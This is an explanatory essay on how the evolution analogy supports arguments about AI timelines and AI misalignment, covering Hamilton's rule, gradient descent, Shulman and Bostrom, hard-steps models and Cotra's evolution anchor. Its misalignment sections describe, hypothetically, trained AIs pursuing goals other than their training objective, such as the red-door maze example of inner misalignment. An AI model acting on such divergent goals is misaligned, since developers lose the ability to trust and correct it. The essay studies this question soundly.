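# The evolution analogy in arguments about AI timelines and AI misalignment

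## One fact about evolution, two arguments about AI

The evolution analogy is the claim that training an artificial intelligence (AI) resembles natural selection closely enough for lessons about evolution to apply to AI. People who write about the future of AI have used it to make two arguments. The timeline argument, about how soon advanced AI will arrive, is that evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, perhaps soon. The misalignment argument is that evolution favoured creatures that spread their genes, yet humans mostly care about other things, so an advanced AI may also end up with goals other than the one its developers trained it for. An AI is misaligned, in this sense, if its goals differ from the ones its developers meant it to have.

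Both arguments start from the fact that evolution produced human minds, but one may be stronger than the other. Comparing them requires some background on how natural selection works and how engineers train AIs.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens when individuals vary, pass their variations on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. One can describe this as a search in which mutation and the shuffling of genes supply new candidates, most of which die out. The search has no foresight. A variant spreads because of how well it does now, regardless of what it might lead to later.

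The peppered moth is a well-measured example. In the nineteenth century soot blackened tree bark in industrial Britain, and a dark form of the moth, which differs from the pale form at a single gene, became common. Since about 1970 the bark has grown cleaner and the dark form has become rare again. To find out why, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a garden near Cambridge. He settled them on branches overnight and counted how many were missing four hours after sunrise. After his death, Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). A dark moth's chance of surviving the day was about 91% of a pale moth's, and Majerus had watched birds eat roughly a quarter of the moths that disappeared. Between 2001 and 2007 the dark form's share of the local wild moths fell from 12% to 1%. Selection had favoured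 dark wings while the bark was black, and it did not prepare the moths for cleaner air.

Counting only an animal's own offspring misses part of what selection favours, because relatives carry copies of many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed a broader measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. It leads to Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how many extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is how many fewer the helper has.

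Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) estimated the terms of the rule in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*. Predators destroy most of these small birds' nests, and some parents that lose a brood late in the season feed another pair's chicks. One helper adds about 0.29 surviving sons to the brood it feeds (the researchers counted sons because most daughters leave the area). The average helper's relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so the gain to its own genes is about 0.047, and a small benefit to the chicks' father brings the total to 0.048. Helping also lowers a bird's chance of surviving to the next year by an estimated 0.23, a loss of 0.029 in the same units. The gain is therefore about two-thirds larger than the loss. The loss is the least certain figure, because Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer how well equally healthy birds would have survived without helping.

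The birds do none of this arithmetic. They recognise kin by calls they learn when young, and a substantial minority end up feeding unrelated chicks, which does nothing for their own genes. Selection favoured a habit that helped spread their genes on average, and the birds follow the habit without having that goal in mind.

### Gradient descent

Engineers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. Each system is a neural network, a very long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random, and that after each output the training program adjusts each one slightly, depending on whether it made the correct answer more or less probable. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably good.

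A network with one parameter can show how gradient descent works. Suppose it predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by a weight *w*, and the training data hold a single example, *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. With *w* = 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is −16, so raising *w* will lower the error. Moving *w* against the slope by 0.05 times the slope's size gives *w* = 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. The next step gives *w* = 2.28 and an error of about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero. In a large network, gradient descent adjusts every parameter this way at once.

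Natural selection involves no such calculation of which way to go, but it does have a rough counterpart to the error, and the comparison rests on this. Both processes have a training objective, meaning a score that the search raises or lowers, whether or not the resulting system has that score as a goal. In the toy network, the score is the squared error. For natural selection, the nearest equivalent is inclusive genetic fitness, although nobody specified it, and the traits that raise it change with the surroundings, as the favoured wing colour did for the moths.

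### The timeline argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec was already comparing evolution with engineering in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and Moravec thought that brains should give engineers the same confidence about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later boiled the argument down to two premises and a conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke it into smaller steps, which run roughly like this:

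1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If it was not extremely hard for an evolutionary process, then it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will probably produce human-level AI before long.

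Shulman and Bostrom regard premise 1 as well established and are willing to grant premise 4. The problems are with premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 ignores the possibility that evolution on Earth got very lucky. Premise 3 requires some confidence in engineers, and we need grounds other than evolution for that confidence. Too little confidence leaves the conclusion unsupported, while a great deal makes the evidence from evolution redundant, because such capable engineers would solve the problem even if blind search had almost no chance of doing so.

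In a more literal version of the argument, engineers rely less on cleverness and instead rerun evolution's search, breeding simulated creatures on very fast computers and keeping the more intelligent ones. Premise 3 then becomes a claim about computing power, so forecasters have tried to estimate the total computation that animal brains did over evolution. This estimate is called the evolution anchor.

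Either way, the argument is about how hard the search is. The goals of the minds the search produced don't affect the argument, which would be the same if every human were devoted to spreading their genes.

### The misalignment argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimizes for. The misalignment argument rests on this distinction. A designer shaped the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not trying to do anything. Plants are much the same, carrying out routines that selection favoured. Humans, however, compare possible plans against their own aims, which need not match the reproductive fitness that selection increased.

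In their toy example for AI, engineers reward a system for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained system may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Applied to evolution and then carried over to AI, the argument looks like this:

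1. Natural selection produced human minds by favouring whatever raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Human minds do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI for an objective resembles natural selection in whatever respects explain that mismatch.
4. So trained AIs will not pursue their training objective.

Contraception and calorie-free sweeteners are the usual evidence for premise 2. Premise 3 often appears in a looser form. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay hostile to the argument, states it as the claim that people develop AIs "in a similar way to the way evolution developed humans". General similarity is not enough, because two processes can be alike in many ways and still differ in the one that determines which goals emerge.

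People also disagree about how strong a conclusion to draw. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak conclusion that when a process selects for some criterion and produces a thing with goals, those goals can differ from the criterion. A single case is enough to show this. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more, describing the comparison in a footnote as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers, they hold that developers will almost certainly fail to give AIs drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training. That conclusion requires some reason to think the human case is typical, which a single case cannot provide.

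The argument also covers only part of what could go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the inner alignment problem, a gap between an AI's goals and its training objective, from the outer alignment problem, a gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. An AI could faithfully pursue a badly chosen objective and still be misaligned. Humans' neglect of genetic fitness is at most evidence about the inner problem.

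### Where the arguments overlap

Set side by side, the premises have less in common than the shared starting point suggests.

| Premise | Timeline argument | Misalignment argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution produced human minds | Yes | Yes |
| Doing so was not extremely hard for evolution | Yes | No |
| What was feasible for evolution is feasible for engineers | Yes | No |
| Engineers will soon do what is feasible for them | Yes | No |
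| Human minds do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness | No | Yes |
| Training shapes an AI's goals much as selection shaped human goals | No | Yes |

The two arguments share only the historical fact. Each also needs a premise connecting evolution to engineering, and these premises differ, although both could be summarized as "AI development is like evolution". The timeline argument requires engineers to be at least roughly as good at finding intelligence as evolution was, but they can use a completely different method. The misalignment argument requires the engineers' method to have the same effect on goals that selection had, so a difference in method could make the argument fail.

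"The analogy" is ambiguous in another way. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), Steven Byrnes separates an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it finds. When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, gradient descent is the outer algorithm, and the inner one is the player that takes in the screen and picks the moves. For humans, natural selection is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one. A useful third level is the finished mind's effects on the world.

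The timeline argument compares searching processes by what each can find and how much computation it needs. The misalignment argument compares how each process relates to the mind it produces. People also invoke evolution in a third dispute, about how suddenly AI's effects on the world will grow. Yudkowsky has pointed out that humans and chimpanzees have very similar DNA but vastly different power over their surroundings, and takes this as a hint that AI could also become powerful in a sudden jump. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that selection for intelligence was weak until late in human evolution, whereas developers constantly push for usefulness, so AI should improve more smoothly. One could take either side of this dispute and still reject both the timeline argument and the misalignment argument.

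People who agree on the level may still disagree about which parts to pair. Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking and behavior to the trained system. This puts the engineers in evolution's place. The fact that humans neglect genetic fitness then bears on the relation between a designer and the code, but not directly on the relation between a training objective and the AI that training produces.

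Someone might distrust the evolution analogy because of doubts about how lucky evolution was, how much computing it used, how precisely engineers can steer their own search, or whether humans neglect their genes as much as people suppose. Any one of these doubts might weaken the conclusions about both AI timelines and misalignment, weaken only one, or weaken one while strengthening the other. So a person who says only that they distrust the analogy has not yet taken a position on either conclusion.

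## Shulman and Bostrom on whether human evolution was a lucky accident

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) compared building AI to building aircraft. Birds show that flight is possible, but flying is very hard with an engine too weak for its weight. With a strong enough engine, even a crude design gets off the ground, and people can then improve it by experiment. Moravec thought AI still lacked the equivalent of that engine, a fast enough computer. He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human visual system, and he thought the gap could close in ten years. He also proposed a general rule that if people find something in nature, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult.

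*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that AI was short of ideas rather than computing power. It doubts that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even on computers a billion times faster, and holds that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. On that view, brains prove that there are ideas left to find, but give little indication of how long people will take to find them.

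In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from two premises, that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that if it did, people can produce AI before long, meaning within centuries. His conclusion allows for exceptions, such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI.

Chalmers saw that a critic could object that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. He responded by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, which he still found plausible. The rewording shows where the critic disagrees. Shulman and Bostrom looked for a reason to think that the luck was small, which the rewording does not provide.

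### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Shulman and Bostrom use the name "argument from problem difficulty" for the general version of the timeline argument, which leaves the engineers' method open. They call the version in which engineers rerun evolution's search the "argument from evolutionary algorithms." This second version replaces confidence in engineers with the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.

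To test the premise about computers, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much brain activity the engineers would have to simulate. Engineers can skip much of what evolution did. They have electricity, for instance, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. But they have to test how intelligent each candidate is, which plausibly requires simulating its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons over the billion years or less that nervous systems have existed.

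The paper starts its estimate of the number of animal neurons with insects. It assumes 10^19 living insects with 10^5 neurons each, for a total of 10^24. The figure per insect is that of a fruit fly and is probably too high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. The paper then multiplies the total by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans made up a negligible share of this before farming, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons altogether.

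The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. It is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does per second. Replaying a billion years in one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes 10^25 × 10^9, or 10^34, times the computing power needed to simulate one neuron in real time.

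| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to replay a billion years in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple models of single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) models | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Detailed models that divide each neuron into parts | about 10^9 to 10^10 | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

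The paper prints the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with the inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating a neuron with only about one operation every 15 minutes.

The slip makes the task look easier than it is. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, going from 10^16 to 10^31 takes almost exactly a century, to 10^34 about 120 years, and to 10^44 nearly 190. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of such growth would not be enough, and that conclusion holds by a wider margin with the corrected figure. Over a year, 10^34 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to the 10^41 FLOP that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra later estimated for evolution.

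Engineers might need far less than this, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence and was an inefficient way to produce it. Some selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A bigger brain also uses more energy and slows growth, so many environments did not favor intelligence, whereas a breeder could select for it directly. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that nobody knows which.

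The neuron count also leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, which evolution didn't need because it took place in the physical world. Engineers could avoid the simulation by giving the creatures robot bodies, but then the important stages might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably do better than a copy of nature. Even so, they doubt that this would reduce the computation enough, and they put more hope in the argument from problem difficulty.

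Both versions still assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. If most planets with life never produce it, replaying one planet's history would usually fail, and engineers might have to replay many. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists a correction for this kind of luck, credited to Ege Erdil, that raises the 10^41 figure by up to six orders of magnitude. The case that Shulman and Bostrom consider would need a much larger correction.

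### The observation selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypothetical cases. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to them, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level minds. In Non-hard Intelligence, there is such a path, and most planets with life produce human-level minds.

Inhabitants of any planet where intelligence evolved would find that evolution had produced them, whether that outcome was likely or a lucky accident. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is around to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only outcomes that produce observers can be observed. We therefore can't infer from the mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth whether it was likely to.

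If the universe were only as large as the part we can see, Hard Intelligence would imply that nobody should exist, because 10^1000 is vastly more than the number of planets in that part. But on some cosmological theories the universe is infinite, and then even events this rare happen somewhere.

In his talk slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. Intelligence differs because anyone who asks how hard it is to evolve must live on a planet where it evolved. Moravec's comparison of intelligence with flight overlooks this difference. Birds are evidence that flight is not too hard, because people could have evolved in a world with no flying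 animals, but people would find human intelligence in their world however hard it was to evolve.

### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads?

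Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some reference class, here everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 10 in 1,000 chance if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

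Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your own existence as evidence that many observers exist, other things being equal. Before you learn your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads, because it would create 100 times as many people. Learning the number still favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two factors cancel and the probability of heads is 50%.

The two answers differ enormously for evolution. Suppose the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings. On self-sampling alone, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, because every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because that hypothesis predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us. Even if other evidence favoured Hard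 Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the combined evidence would still overwhelmingly favour Non-hard Intelligence.

Self-indication does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If minds evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilizations would be on a planet as old as ours, and some alien species might already have settled the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom think self-indication is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as Hard Intelligence implies.

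The self-indication assumption may draw too much certainty from too little evidence. It implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must be certain that they live in one. It also strongly supports the idea that we are computer simulations, since an advanced civilization could run so many of them. Some philosophers accept these results. To persuade those who find them absurd, the timeline argument needs evidence that still supports it under the self-sampling assumption.

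### Clever animals

Observers must find that every evolutionary step leading to them happened at least once, but they need not find that any step happened twice or on another branch of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability, such as sonar, is evidence that the ability is fairly easy to evolve, at least from the point where the lineages separated.

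Moravec was already collecting cases of intelligence evolving independently in 1976. He describes a film in which someone drops a corked fishbowl containing a lobster near an octopus. After several attempts, the octopus wraps three arms round the bowl and one round the cork, and pulls. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, so octopus intelligence evolved almost entirely separately from ours.

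The evolutionary lines of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec points out that birds do much of their learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack, which suggests that birds evolved similar abilities in a different way. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors. Moravec reports that when people put bells on some elephants to stop them from raiding plantations at night, the elephants stuffed the bells with mud.

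These animals make it hard to believe that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's. But luck may have mattered elsewhere. Crow intelligence may not scale, just as a program can beat everyone at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. No other lineage is known to have reached the human level, so the last stretch could be the hard one. But the lack of a second example is weak evidence, because humans have wiped out or crowded out potential rivals, and the first species to reach that level may usually do the same.

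The luck could also have come earlier, in the worm that was the common ancestor of all these animals. They all inherited neurons from it, and they may have inherited something less obvious too. Eyes, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had, so the number of times doesn't prove that eyes are easy to evolve. In the same way, the worm's nervous system may have had some rare feature that allowed its descendants to evolve cleverer brains. Shulman thinks this is possible, but he also thinks the hard step could have come between clever animals and humans, or that intelligence could be easy to evolve, and we can't tell which is right by counting clever species.

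### Hard steps and locks

The timing of evolution is also evidence, and some of it counts against the timeline argument. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period when the Earth can support life. On current estimates the planet is about 4.5 billion years old and will become uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet like ours has, we should expect to have appeared early. If it typically took about as long as the planet had, that would be a coincidence, since biology and the life of a star have no obvious connection. If it typically took far longer, intelligence would never evolve on most such planets, and where it did, it would often appear late. Carter concluded that the last case was the likely one, and that intelligent life is rare.

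He explained the rarity by proposing one or two hard steps, meaning essential steps that would on average take longer than a planet has. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the idea with locks. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error within an hour, and the average times for the locks are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the times might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks opened faster, but the other three took similar times despite their different averages. Because we hear only about people who opened every lock within the hour, even a lock with an average time of a million years would appear to take about as long as those three.

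Suppose a planet must pass *n* hard steps in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening per year. The chance of passing them all within *t* years is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*, and the difficulty of the steps affects only the constant of proportionality. Among planets that pass them all within their habitable period *T*, that constant cancels, and the share that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. So we can learn something from the timing about how many hard steps there were, but not about how hard they were.

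For the Earth, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With one hard step, about 80% of successful planets would have finished by this stage of their habitable period. Hanson calculated that with seven, only 21% would have. With twenty, the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is below one in a billion. The time left over at the end should also resemble the time between hard steps. The Earth has about a billion years left, which suggests a handful of steps spread across its history.

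This rules out the worry that the evolution of the brain needed hundreds of separate strokes of luck that engineers would have to match. Under the model, it is also very unlikely that two hard steps fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The chance is under 1% if there were seven hard steps in all. One hard step in that period remains possible, and one of Carter's candidates was a final breakthrough in the human brain. If most of the hard steps came earlier, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, they matter little to engineers, who can start with computers.

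Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most have a design that can never support human-level thought, and whichever design comes first prevents the others from spreading. Most planets would then lose the chance of human-level intelligence early, but the model's timetable would be unchanged on planets where a suitable design came first. Shulman and Bostrom admit that timing can't reveal this kind of luck, which matters for AI. The existence of clever animals can't reveal it either if they all inherited the suitable design.

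The limit on the number of hard steps is also less firm if disasters can undo evolutionary progress. An asteroid might wipe out every species that had passed some hard step. Planets would then tend to evolve intelligence only if the later steps came quickly, before the next disaster, so more hard steps could fit into the same history. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended Carter's model to cover such disasters in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Shulman and Bostrom had also considered the problem, and thought that plausible rates of catastrophe would change the number of steps only modestly, because a longer history also gives more chances to succeed.

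### Were there any hard steps?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. For most of its history the Earth had too little oxygen for us. This gives geologists a ready reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, which Carter had said was difficult to think of.

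Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest places where people live permanently. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history to date. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so an industrial civilization could not have come much earlier either. Animals and complex cells need far less oxygen, but their ancestors probably also had to wait, until a little over 2 billion years ago. On this account, evolution may have been quick once conditions allowed each step, and humans came late because the conditions they needed arose late.

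Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. The first lineage to make a breakthrough may fill the available space and keep later ones out. Or the breakthrough may have had several origins, all but one of which left no trace. Biologists long believed, for example, that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done it separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If such a small group had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about it.

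Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, astronomers should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that any particular step might have had to wait for the right conditions, but he thinks the theory fails to explain why the steps are roughly evenly spread across the Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time the planet has left. Hard steps predict this pattern, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them. He also asks why the sky looks empty if intelligent life is a likely outcome. In a note he added in February 2025, he argued that if intelligent life is likely, something after our present stage must stop nearly every civilization from spreading visibly through space.

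Hanson is right that rising oxygen doesn't by itself predict even spacing. But the evidence for even spacing is weak, because it comes from only five events (the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans), with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Hanson and others had also proposed even spacing as a test for hard steps, so some of the evenness may come from how people chose the events.

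This dispute matters less to the timeline argument than one might expect. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolving intelligence was not very hard, and it took billions of years mostly because the planet changed slowly. Engineers don't face delays such as the wait for oxygen. If Hanson is right, intelligent life is rare, but most of the hard steps probably came long before there were brains. In either case, the growth of the brain did not require a long series of unlikely events. The premise that Shulman and Bostrom set out to test therefore holds up fairly well, though the evidence can't rule out a lucky design in the first nervous systems or a single hard step somewhere between apes and humans.

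### What luck does to the misalignment argument

If human-level intelligence evolved on only one of 10^1000 planets, the timeline argument would be seriously weakened, because evolution's success would be almost no evidence about whether engineers can do the same. But people would still use contraception, and their goals would still differ from inclusive genetic fitness by just as much. The misalignment argument has no premise about how likely evolution was to produce a mind, so someone who became convinced that human evolution was a fluke could give up the timeline argument and have no reason yet to change their view of what AIs would want if engineers did build them.

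The selection effect mostly doesn't affect the misalignment argument. As far as anyone knows, a species could devote itself to spreading its genes and still develop science, so the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness is more like sonar, which observers don't need, than like intelligence, which they do. Suppose the mismatch occurs in 1% of civilizations on one theory and in all of them on another. Finding it in ourselves then favours the second theory by 100 to 1. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both give this ratio, provided that the two theories predict equally many civilizations.

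A selection effect could still make humans a biased sample in another way, though this is speculative. If curiosity and other interests unrelated to having children help a species develop science, then most species able to discuss the question will show the mismatch, even if evolved minds in general do not.

A bigger weakness is that the argument rests on a single species. One case is good evidence that the mismatch isn't very rare, but it favours "always" over "half the time" by only 2 to 1. Suppose someone initially treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one case, they should expect a frequency of about two-thirds and give only about a 10% chance that it is above 95%. That is a reason to worry about misalignment, but it falls well short of the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. The billions of people alive today add little evidence, because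 they all inherited their minds from the same evolutionary history.

The octopuses and crows support the timeline argument, as separate successes of the same search, but they don't support the misalignment argument in the same way. Like the long-tailed tits, they show that selection can build useful habits in an animal that knows nothing about fitness. The human case is striking because people can understand genetic fitness and still not care much about it, and no other species is known to be in that position.

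Luck may also limit what we can learn about misalignment from the human case. If many designs for a mind work and evolution found a common one, human motivation is at least a fair sample of what such a search produces. But if evolution found a one-in-10^1000 design, our lack of concern for spreading our genes might be peculiar to that design, and a mind that engineers reached by another route might not share it. Such luck would weaken the misalignment argument somewhat, but much less than it would weaken the timeline argument. Examples from other evolved species would help with the problem of relying on a single case, but they would all be products of natural selection, so the argument would still need a reason to think that gradient descent shapes goals in the same way.

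## Cotra's estimate of the computing evolution used

Even if evolution needed little luck to find human intelligence, its search may have been too big for engineers to match. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a century of faster hardware would make a literal rerun feasible. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, later used a similar estimate of evolution's computing as one input to a forecast. A survey found that only people's own thinking influenced their AI timelines more than her forecast did.

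Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how many FLOP, or arithmetic operations, the training would take with the methods of 2020. Then she projected how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make the training affordable.

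### The six anchors

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra had no record of how much computation it takes to train one. She used the human brain instead, as the one known case of general intelligence. But it is unclear what should count as "training" a brain. It could be the years a person spends growing up, or all the time since the first neurons evolved.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one person's brain performs from birth to their most productive age. Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and that people take about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach that age, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. This is only about ten times what DeepMind had used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. She thought AI would need roughly a thousand times more computation than a person, because AI systems learn much more slowly from experience.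 AlphaStar, for instance, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which engineers would have to supply in some other way.

These allowances brought the estimate to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra then raised it to 10^28, because companies could already have afforded much of the range below that, and none had produced anything transformative.

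Three other anchors start from the brain's speed instead of its total work. Cotra imagined a neural network that performs 10^16 FLOP for each second's worth of human experience, ten times her figure for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the FLOP per second of experience and *N* is the number of training examples, which grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. *H*, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse.

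Cotra was less sure about *H* than about anything else in the model. A word or so can be enough to show whether a network is improving at grammar, but it might take months to show whether one is improving at learning how to pick up a new profession. She made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. With a medium horizon, each example takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, so about 10^14 examples take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is her central estimate.

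The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so perhaps engineers could find an equally compact way to specify a brain-sized network. Cotra doubted that they would do so soon. She calculated that if this were easy, training a program to learn new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, yet nobody had managed to make one.

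The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra weighted each of the six anchors by her probability that it correctly describes the least computing needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
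| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Evolution influences these figures more than the evolution anchor's 10% weight suggests. The genome anchor and the long-horizon anchor also assume that transformative AI needs some ability that natural selection worked on for a long time, such as learning new skills from little experience. Both use horizons of a year or more because natural selection gets feedback only about once a generation. The three anchors together have 35% of the weight.

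### From worms to 10^41 FLOP

To estimate how much computation animals' brains performed during evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the total FLOP/s of all the animals alive at a typical moment.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first neurons to when animals split off from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

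For the animals, she counted nematodes, which are tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive at once run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she assumed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Together the worms perform 10^21 × 10^4, or 10^25, FLOP/s. The 7 billion people alive in 2020, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, performed 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much. But there were few or no people for almost all of evolution, so she left them out. The total is then

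10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

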